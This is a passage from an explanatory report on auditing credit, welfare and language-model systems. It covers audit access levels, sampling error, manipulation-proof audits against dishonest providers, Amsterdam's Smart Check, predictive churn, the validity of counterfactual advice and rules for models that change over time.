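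An imperfect explanation can also lead people to miss an error. In the credit-risk model on which the two methods disagreed, LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. If the lender had recorded home ownership wrongly and its letter listed SHAP's top four features, the applicant would have checked four correct entries and concluded that the file was correct. A lender's safest option is therefore to give applicants every recorded value the model used, or tell them where to get those values, and use the explanation to suggest which to check first.

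Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a poor explanation, but it was specific enough to conflict with the refusal. The Vienna court could tell from the conflict that something was wrong, but not what it was. More than five years after the first ruling in her favour, CK was still waiting to find out.

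## What an auditor can establish by testing a model from outside

An applicant like CK sees one decision, while an auditor can send a model thousands of applications and compare its answers. This is enough to measure the gap in approval rates between two groups, however complex the model is. But the auditor can't guarantee how the model treats people who weren't in the test without also knowing something about the model or looking inside it.

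### Levels of access

| What the auditor gets | In the loan example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | "Approve" or "refuse" for each application sent | Approval rates by group, and whether changing one fact changes the decision |
| Answers with explanations | Also a reason or a counterfactual for each decision | Whether the reasons fit the answers that similar applicants get |
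| Parameters | The numbers 40, 40, 30 and 20 | The score of any possible applicant, without asking the lender |
| Training data and documents | The 20,000 old loans, with notes on which ones the lender removed | Where the parameters came from, and whom the data leave out |

Explanations are most useful to an auditor who knows that the model is simple. In a linear model whose features are exact amounts, such as income and debts, the closest counterfactual lies on the boundary between approval and refusal, and the straight line from the applicant to it meets the boundary at a right angle. An auditor can therefore work out the whole boundary from one answer and its closest counterfactual. Explanations of complex models reveal much less and take a lot of work to check.

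*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of the vocabulary for describing an auditor's access. Access only to a model's answers is "black-box", even if the model is as simple as Model 1. Access to the parameters is "white-box", and access to data, code and documents is "outside-the-box". An auditor can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse, so an auditor with every parameter may still be unable to examine the training data.

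"Grey-box" access lies between black-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues use the term for limited internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and retrieved documents of a system in use, but not the parameters. A lender that rents its language model might have this kind of access. Because the definitions differ, an audit report is clearer if it lists what the auditor received.

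Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than a system's answers. Nobody can try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the lender refuses someone with a long-held job and low debts, an auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the score, the bankruptcy rule or a misread date caused it.

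*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe by a professional auditor of such systems, dismissed the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats a model's answers as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that they are evidence about the particular system under audit, that the method works on any type of model, and that the auditor can repeat a question as often as they like. The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for, since answers alone can settle only some questions.

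### What auditors get now

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading AI models had relied on the models' answers and a few documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that most outside assessments still used public information and public products. Some developers give outsiders more access, but under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

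Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The lowest matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that companies increasingly restrict information about their data and model designs, although some, such as the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek, publish part of it.

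The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that access to the model's answers and minimal information might be enough to evaluate a minor update, while a model with much greater capabilities would require some internal access.

These works concern general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act provides for independent organisations, called notified bodies, to examine a system's technical documents and test it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that this happens only in certain cases, such as for some biometric systems. Companies also run internal audits, but outsiders rarely learn the results. Developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, so they may not have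 written the documents an auditor is entitled to see.

### Measuring a gap between two groups

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender approves men more often than women. The auditor draws a random sample of each from past applicants, sends their files to the model and counts the approvals. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

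margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With 1,000 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two groups is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points either way. If the model approves 520 of the men and 460 of the women, the measured gap is 6 points, and the gap among all applicants is probably between 1.6 and 10.4 points.

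The formula doesn't include any property of the model, so the margin is the same for a model with four parameters as for one with a trillion. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its answers. Casper and colleagues criticise Google for making this claim without evidence, but it is reasonable for this measurement.

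Halving the margin of error, however, takes four times as many people, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 19,200 per group. An auditor who wants the figure for self-employed women over 60 may not find that many. The auditor also can't tell from a gap alone what caused it. Men and women may differ, for example, in how long they have held their jobs. To find out whether the model uses sex directly, the auditor would have to change only that entry in each file.

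The calculation assumes that the people in the sample resemble real applicants, that the model version stays fixed, and that the model gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. The results of answers-only audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if these assumptions hold, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the match as guaranteed. The assumptions can fail even when nobody intends to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies gave researchers data with errors that undermined the researchers' published work.

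### What the untested answers could be

Suppose the lender reveals scores and an auditor tests four profiles, one that meets none of the three criteria and three that each meet a different one. Under Model 1, the first profile scores 40 and the others score 80 (job), 70 (debts) and 60 (account). An auditor who knows that the model is a scorecard can use these scores to work out all four parameters, and then the scores for the other four possible profiles.

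Under Model 2 the same tests give 80, 80, 30 and 20. A scorecard with these scores would give −30 points to someone who meets all three criteria, but Model 2 gives 90. If the model could assign any score to any combination of criteria, an auditor can infer nothing about the four untested scores from the four tested ones.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. The provider tells the auditor what type of model it uses. The auditor then chooses people to test, and can use the earlier answers to decide whom to test next. Afterwards, the auditor considers every model of that type that would have given the same answers, and asks how much the gap between two groups could differ from one such model to another. If the type can fit any pattern of answers, the result is:

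range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of group 1 tested) − (share of group 2 tested)

Before any tests, the gap between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from +1 (the model approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2) to −1 (the reverse), a range of 2. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the auditor tests 100 in each and finds 50 approvals in each. The measured gap is zero, but the model might approve all 900 untested people in group 1 and none in group 2, which would make the approval rates 95% and 5%. It might also do the opposite, so the gap could be anywhere from +0.9 to −0.9, a range of 1.8.

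The formula depends only on how many people the auditor tests in each group, so no method of choosing them can do better than random sampling. The same is true if the provider doesn't disclose the type of model, because the auditor then has to allow for every possible pattern of answers.

The theorem is consistent with the sampling formula, which gives a margin of about 14 points for 100 people per group, because the two make different assumptions. The formula assumes that the model was fixed before the auditor drew the sample, so the people tested fairly represent everyone else. The theorem allows the provider to use a different model later, provided it agrees on the tested cases, so the auditor can't infer from those cases how that model treats anyone else.

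### Why capacity makes the difference

No real type of model can fit every possible pattern for a large population. To show what happens at intermediate capacities, Godinot and colleagues analyse a toy model that stores a list of people to approve and refuses everyone else. Its capacity is the length of the list.

Suppose the same two groups of 1,000 have 100 people tested in each, and the list has room for only 50 more names after the approvals found in the test. Those names could all belong to group 1 or all to group 2, so the gap can vary by 0.05 either way, a range of 0.1. With room for 900 more names, the range is 1.8, the same as for a model that could fit anything.

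For real types of model, the researchers measured capacity with random labels. They gave each person a random yes or no and looked for the model of that type that matched the labels best:

capacity = average of (matches − mismatches) / number of people

A type of model that can match any labels scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores close to 0. If the best model of a type matches 900 of 1,000 random labels, the score for that set is 0.8. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the score measures only how freely models of that type can give different answers to different people.

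The experiments covered about 500 settings of four types of model: linear models, perceptrons (a simple forerunner of today's neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees. The data covered 395 school students, 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS records and 22,268 adults whose income the models had to classify. In the main experiments, the simulated auditor tested a random 10% of each dataset.

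On all three datasets, the range of possible gaps grew with capacity. Linear models and perceptrons left very little uncertainty on the two larger datasets, whatever their settings. For the tree-based models with the highest capacity, the range came close to its theoretical maximum on the income and student data, so the auditor would have had to test most of the population to get a useful guarantee. On the COMPAS data, no model type had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was smaller. The student data covered only 395 students, so even simple models could fit many patterns and were harder to audit.

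### How far the worst case applies to an honest provider

An honest provider normally chooses the settings that predict best on new cases. On the two larger datasets, those settings had fairly low capacity, and the range of possible gaps was close to zero. This fits Rudin's argument that very flexible models tend to do worse when outcomes are noisy. A lender that picks boosted trees for their accuracy may therefore be easy to audit if it tells the auditor the model type and settings.

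An auditor can't assume that a model has low capacity because it predicts well, since in most of the experiments the settings that were hardest to audit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiments also predate the tabular foundation models that now lead the benchmarks and did not cover language models, so the reassuring result may not extend to either.

For an honest lender that keeps one model version, the sampling margin holds and the worst case never arises. But an auditor who sees only the model's answers can't tell this lender from one for which the margin would be misleading. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than the model's answers or some form of proof.

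### Tests and proofs that need less trust

A small test is sensitive to wrong answers. With 200 people per group, each one moves the measured gap by half a percentage point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a remedy in which the provider answers a large pool of cases and the auditor reads only some of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides which ones from the provider. The provider then has to answer reliably across the whole pool. Reading one answer from a 128-mebibyte pool takes about 0.03 seconds, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary test.

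The auditor also needs some check cases whose correct answers are known from another source, such as the decisions real customers received. If 5% of the answers in the pool differ from what real customers get, ten random check cases have a 40% chance of including at least one of the differing answers, and 50 have a 92% chance. In the researchers' experiments, hiding the check cases often roughly doubled the chance of noticing altered answers, but it helped little where one group was very small. In a dataset of online posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, the chance of noticing altered answers stayed very low even with 50 check cases.

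An auditor can use cryptographic proofs to check which model gave the answers. The provider first publishes a commitment to one set of parameters, as in *ExpProof*. It then supplies a proof with each answer, both in the audit and in daily use, that the committed model produced it. If every proof is valid, the same model gave all the answers and the sampling margin applies. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe related methods that prove a decision tree was trained under a fairness rule or certify fairness on the cases a system receives in use.

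These proofs require the provider's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. They also can't show that the inputs were correct, so a proof would still be valid if a clerk had mistyped an applicant's start date. Secure chips that certify which program they ran are an alternative, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

An auditor who has the parameters can compute the answers directly. For Model 1, that means reading four numbers. For boosted trees, the auditor could score every past applicant in the file instead of a sample. Replaying real decisions would then show, within the limits described earlier, whether the auditor's copy behaves like the model in use.

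Internal access also speeds up the search for faults in neural networks. An auditor who sees only a model's answers has to alter the inputs one at a time to find which small change raises a score fastest. This takes thousands of queries for a model with thousands of inputs. With the parameters, the auditor can work out how much a small change to each input would affect the score in a single calculation. Casper and colleagues add that auditors can retrain a copy of the model to look for dormant abilities. A company can protect its trade secrets by having auditors run such tests on its own servers or in a secure room, without letting them copy the parameters.

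### Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually wide access to Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose curves people can read. It used 15 features and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age.

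In 2023 the news organisation Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. It also shared several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from releasing applicants' records. The journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

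The totals show how much an audit depends on the standard it applies. These figures for the city's original model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
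| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

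In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the adjusted model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city stopped the project in late November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

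Part of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged about 15% of each, the margin of error on the gap would have been 3.5 percentage points. A 22% difference between the groups would have been slightly smaller, at about 3.3 points. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal hard to explain, although the analysts had the model, its code and the totals. Analysts can read from the curves how a model scores an application, but not how many of the next 1,600 applicants it will wrongly flag.

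The outside analysis found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the adjustment for nationality had widened that gap. The city later confirmed that its own bias tests had not covered parenthood.

The journalists still had to trust the totals, because they couldn't check them against individual records. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But when officials repeated parts of the analysis, they couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered each group separately, so they couldn't show how the model treated people who belonged to two groups, such as women with a migration background.

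The public documents were less reliable than the tests. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still contains claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

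## What happens to explanations and audits when the model changes

Amsterdam's register entry is out of date because the city didn't revise the text after the pilot. A refusal letter or an audit report that was correct when written can also go out of date when the lender or one of its suppliers changes the model.

### The applicant comes back

In June 2026 the lender refused the applicant under Model 1 and wrote that two years in the job would have secured the loan. Suppose the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2 on 1 July and the applicant tries again in September. J is now 1, and D and A are still 1. Model 1 would have given 130 points, but Model 2 gives 90, the same score as in June, and the lender refuses again.

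The June explanation was correct on the day, and the advice in it failed anyway.

The applicant sees the same score twice and may suspect that nobody updated the start date. The lender can rule this out if its decision record names the model version, because the September inputs give 90 under Model 2 and 130 under Model 1.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | The lender adds recent loans, and the job feature falls from 40 points to 35 |
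| Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples | The language model's developer trains it to give shorter answers, and it starts to misread some dates |
| A new threshold or prompt | The lender asks when the person joined the employer, not when they started the current job, so J changes for people who were recently promoted |
| A change in how an unchanged model runs | The cloud company moves the language model to other chips |
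| Replacement by a successor | Model 2 replaces Model 1 |

The lender knows when it retrains its own model or edits a prompt, but it may not know when a supplier changes the language model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests) can look healthy on the usual measures, such as speed and uptime, while its behaviour changes. The causes it lists include new parameters, different hardware and quantization (storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory).

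Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes were to models with public parameters, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

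Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. At first the company found it hard to distinguish users' complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

### How many decisions flip

When a lender retrains a model, it usually checks that the new version is at least as accurate as the old one. That check can miss a large number of changed decisions. Researchers call the share of changed decisions predictive churn:

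churn = (people whose decision differs between the two versions) / (all people)

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an old version that is right 90% of the time and a new one that is right 91% of the time. If the new version only corrects mistakes, 1% of decisions change, but if the two versions make their mistakes on entirely different people, 19% change.

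They then measured churn on three datasets, including credit and mortgage data. To imitate a large update, they trained a neural network on half the data and then on all of it, and between 4.2% and 5.8% of predictions flipped. To imitate a small update, they started with 95% of the data, and between 0.7% and 2.9% flipped. The AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, was about 0.89 throughout.

Predictions can flip even without new data. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, changed small neural networks in eight ways and averaged the results over four datasets. Here are five of the eight:

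| What changed | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Training data drawn again at random from the same cases | 4.9% |
| Size or shape of the network | 4.7% |
| Random starting parameters only | 4.6% |
| Up to 20% more training data | 2.2% |
| Very small random changes to the parameters | 1.0% |

The third row is the most troubling for a refused applicant, because the data and the training method stayed the same. On the FICO credit data, five networks that differed only in their starting parameters were almost equally accurate (72.7% to 73.5%). The Rashomon effect occurs over time here, as the lender replaces one good model with another that disagrees with it about some people.

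At 5% churn, an update would change a lender's decisions on about 1,000 of 20,000 applicants. The lender can identify some of these applicants in advance by training several equally good models and noting where their predictions differ. In experiments by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, this method caught 47% to 68% of the predictions that later flipped in a large update, and 73% to 85% in a small one. A lender could send these borderline cases to a loan officer, or at least warn the applicants that its advice may not hold after an update.

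### How long advice lasts

*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, a 2020 paper, named the returning applicant's problem. An unfortunate counterfactual event occurs when someone follows a counterfactual's recommendation, but retraining has meanwhile made the effort worthless.

Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often advice to refused applicants still works after the model changes. They generated counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have led to approval, for refused applicants in the FICO data and tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. With the standard method of Wachter and colleagues, the advice still worked in only 52.1% of cases. That method looks for the smallest sufficient change, so an applicant who follows the advice tends to land just past the cutoff, and a slight shift in the cutoff can lead to another refusal.

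Several newer methods are designed to give advice that stays valid when the model changes, and three of them succeeded in about 98% to 100% of cases on the same data. But their advice required applicants to change their circumstances by more than twice as much. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) had already proved that there is a trade-off between how much a person must change and how likely a model update is to invalidate the advice.

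A method can also protect advice against one kind of model change but not another. On medical data, advice from a method designed for small parameter changes still worked after 94% of such changes, but after only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. A lender that calls its advice "robust" should therefore say which changes it tested.

Advice holds up even less well if the model keeps changing. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, continuously updated models on artificial data in which the true pattern gradually shifted. By the end, only 29% to 35% of the initial advice from one of the most robust methods still worked on the hardest dataset, compared with 71% to 75% on a second and almost all of it on a third. They also built a program that adjusts old advice after each update, which kept nearly all of it valid. This would help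 applicants only if the lender sent them the corrections, and those who had already spent a year following the original advice might not welcome a change.

Advice to applicants can itself cause the model to change. Suppose a lender's letter advises applicants to stay in a job for two years, and many stay who would otherwise have left, but they repay no better than before. When the lender retrains on their loans, the model will give fewer points for two years in a job. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if it still works after the lender retrains on data from the people who followed it, however many there are.

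In the loan example, the advice brought the applicant to 130 points, 30 above the approval mark. That margin would have protected them against an ordinary retraining of Model 1, but even a larger one would not have helped when a different type of model replaced it.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of changes in language models. It gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers and asked which were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called nearly every number composite. It also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

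Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, objected that all the numbers tested in that version were prime. It added 500 composite numbers without small factors and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime. It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability. The later version of the study, which contains the figures above, includes composites, but it drew them from all composite numbers, many of which are easy to recognise because they are even or end in 5. That probably explains why the March version of GPT-4 did so much better in the later study.

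Whether a language model has lost an ability or merely needs a different prompt matters less to a lender than to a researcher. If the model starts to misread dates, applicants suffer in either case.

Comparing versions of a language model requires a baseline, because even the same version can answer differently when a question is repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found such differences in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The paper also describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

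### A fairness audit repeated after a year

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked how such changes affect an audit. Language models acted as a venture capital fund. Each received a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names suggested different genders and origins. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same countries.

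Each model assessed each of the resulting 216 founders 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

Four models took part in the first round. The money columns show how much more the average graduate of an elite university received, counting a refusal as zero:

| Model in September 2025 | Extra for elite graduates | What happened to the model | Extra from its successor, September 2026 |
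|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | €32,141 | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €21,051 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €19,691 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | The host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | €75,055 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | €16,950 | Still available under the same name; OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027 | €24,987 |

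An auditor returning after a year could therefore have repeated the test on only one of the four models, GPT-4.1. Its extra amount had fallen to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how much the amounts vary), and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Facchini compared nine such effects together, and a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. Facchini had kept the prompts from both years, and they were identical character for character.

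The bias itself persisted across models from five providers, with elite graduates receiving more in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October 2026 Facchini tried six models on six pitches and found a clear advantage for elite graduates in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The preference for elite graduates could change form, however. The old DeepSeek model funded elite graduates at a rate 7 percentage points higher than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor widened the gap in funding rates to 33 points but narrowed the gap in amounts to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

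Facchini concludes that the bias affects a whole class of models, but the evidence comes from one model on one date. That evidence stops being current when the provider changes the model, often at short notice. In the public documents of six firms, Facchini found that promised notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three. OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

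The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1 than for the retired models. No single effect was clearly different once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for testing nine effects. The 2025 responses also don't record which model produced them, so Facchini can't tell whether the change happened because OpenAI ran GPT-4.1 differently or because it substituted another model.

Facchini also formed the theory after collecting the data from September 2025 and September 2026, so those results can't count as an independent test of it. Three of the four successors ran a year later than the models they replaced, which mixes the effect of a new model with the effect of time. Each 2026 model ran only twice on the original pitch, too few times to show how much its results normally vary. GPT-4.1's results barely changed between September and October 2026, but the advantage under Anthropic's Claude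 Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in those five weeks, although its version label didn't change. Facchini acknowledges that a preference for elite universities isn't necessarily unfair.

These limits make the size and cause of the changes less certain, but three of the four models were no longer available for a second audit by the same route. That is enough to show that a yearly check can miss a great deal.

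### Updates that preserve an audited result

An auditor might try to establish in advance which updates would leave the result of an audit intact. Suppose that an auditor finds that Model 1 approves men and women equally often:

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all three criteria | 30 | 20 |
| Have a steady job and meet one other criterion | 20 | 30 |
| Approved by Model 1 | 50 | 50 |
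| Approved by Model 2 | 20 | 30 |

Model 2 refuses everyone who meets all three criteria, so the switch opens a gap of 10 percentage points. An update can also harm individuals without changing a fairness result. If the update instead turned five approvals in each group into refusals, the gap would stay at zero, but ten people would lose their loans.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) turns this into a general theory. The lender gives the auditor a sample of decisions and names the set of models it might switch to. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model made the original decisions. In a weak audit, the auditor estimates the gap and finds one candidate model that reproduces it as closely as possible. In a strong audit, the auditor finds all such models, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class. The lender could then switch to any model in that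 class without changing the audited gap by more than a small margin.

Earlier work required a new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. Those cases were so informative that the lender could hardly change the model. The new theory requires only that the gap stay the same.

If the lender names N candidates, the number of decisions that suffices for a weak audit is of the order of:

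(18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the audit fails. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 candidates, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions. For a single fixed model, the sampling formula for a gap between two groups gives about 1,540 at the same margin. The audit needs the extra decisions because the sample has to represent the population well for every candidate at once. The number of decisions grows fairly slowly as candidates are added, and a million candidates would take about 136,000.

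Many types of model contain infinitely many candidates, because a parameter can take any value. For these, the number of decisions an auditor needs depends on how many different gaps in approval rates the models can produce. With two men and one woman, there are eight patterns of approval and refusal but only five different gaps, because approving everyone gives the same gap as approving nobody, and it doesn't matter which of the two men a model approves. Ajarra and Basu base a measure of complexity, the SP dimension, on this kind of counting (SP stands for statistical parity, or equal approval rates). The number of decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension. This dimension is never larger than the standard measure of how hard it is to learn the model itself, so an auditor can often check a gap without reconstructing the model. If the lender might switch to a type of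 model that can fit any pattern for any number of people, no sample is large enough.

In practice, far fewer decisions may be enough. Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple linear model with neural networks and random forests, using the COMPAS data and a set of student records. With 1,000 decisions, they estimated the gap between groups to within about 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student records. But they tested only a finite sample of possible replacements. The method also assumes that the lender names its candidate models honestly and that future applicants resemble past ones. If more people with old bank accounts start to apply from one group than from the other, the gap can change even though the model hasn't.

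### Rules for systems that change

Regulators use different triggers for a new check. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. The one-year limit is simple to enforce, but by itself it wouldn't require a new audit if a supplier replaced the model the day after an audit.

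Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 would probably qualify, but a routine yearly retraining might not if the provider had planned for it. The provider of a credit-scoring system generally carries out the assessment itself, so it is the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

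The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Facchini notes that the rules leave a general-purpose model inside such a system under the control of the model's developer, and finds no required notice period for changes to the model. The written agreements that providers must now make with their suppliers could fill this gap if providers insist on a notice clause.

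The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software before they are made. The maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its product, describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what their effects might be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may require one.

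A lender could write a similar plan for Model 1. The plan might let the lender retrain the scorecard every year if no more than 3% of decisions flip, the gap between men and women moves by less than two percentage points, and no feature starts to count in the opposite direction. Model 2 would fail the last test, because low debts reduce the score of an applicant who meets neither of the other criteria.

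The FDA's approach seems the best of the three for a model that its owner controls, because it permits useful updates and sets limits that an auditor can check. It works less well for a lender that rents a language model, because the lender can't promise what its supplier will do. It also needs a regulator with enough staff to read the plans.

### Keeping, labelling and retesting versions

The simplest remedy is to keep using one version of the model. Four of the six firms in Facchini's study offer fixed names, each meant to refer always to the same model. Only Anthropic promises this without restrictions, though its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. A fixed name also lasts only until the provider retires the model.

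Staying with an old version has drawbacks. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again on 1 July 2026, it had added a new safety filter and left the parameters unchanged. A customer who froze the whole system would have gone without the filter, just as a customer who froze Claude in August 2025 would have kept the bugs. Credit models also become outdated, since one trained on loans from 2015 to 2019 has no information about how borrowers have coped with later changes in prices and interest rates.

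A version label on every answer interferes less with updating. Google now redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a list of changes on its website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the announcement. Labels would solve that problem if they named the model that actually answered. To reveal a change in how the provider runs the same model, they would also have to identify its server software and settings.

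Archived models make it possible to settle disputes about past decisions. The lender can keep Model 1 by storing four numbers and an approval mark. For a language model, usually only the developer can keep the parameters, and auditors can't use an archive without access to it. Anthropic has said that it will preserve its models' parameters for as long as the company exists, which leaves open the possibility of later audits. An old model with known security flaws is also safer in an archive, where auditors can still query it, than in daily use.

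Auditing the model whenever it changes would address the weakness of a yearly schedule, but somebody has to notice the change. The lender can test again when it sees a retirement notice or a new version label. To catch unannounced changes, it can send the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with questions where the model is close to switching between two answers, so even a tiny change in the model shows up. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers have tried it on 131 endpoints. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that methods designed to tell one model from another tend to average out small variations within a model, so a lender should choose a method built to detect them.

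A detected change to the model may not affect any applicant, so the lender could first run a fixed set of old applications through the new version and count how many decisions change. It would then order a full audit only if that number exceeded a limit it had set beforehand. Urgent security fixes shouldn't have to wait for this test, since the lender can install them immediately, run the test the same day and review any affected decisions afterwards. Retraining or replacing the model is rarely so urgent, and the lender can test the new version before it affects any applicant.

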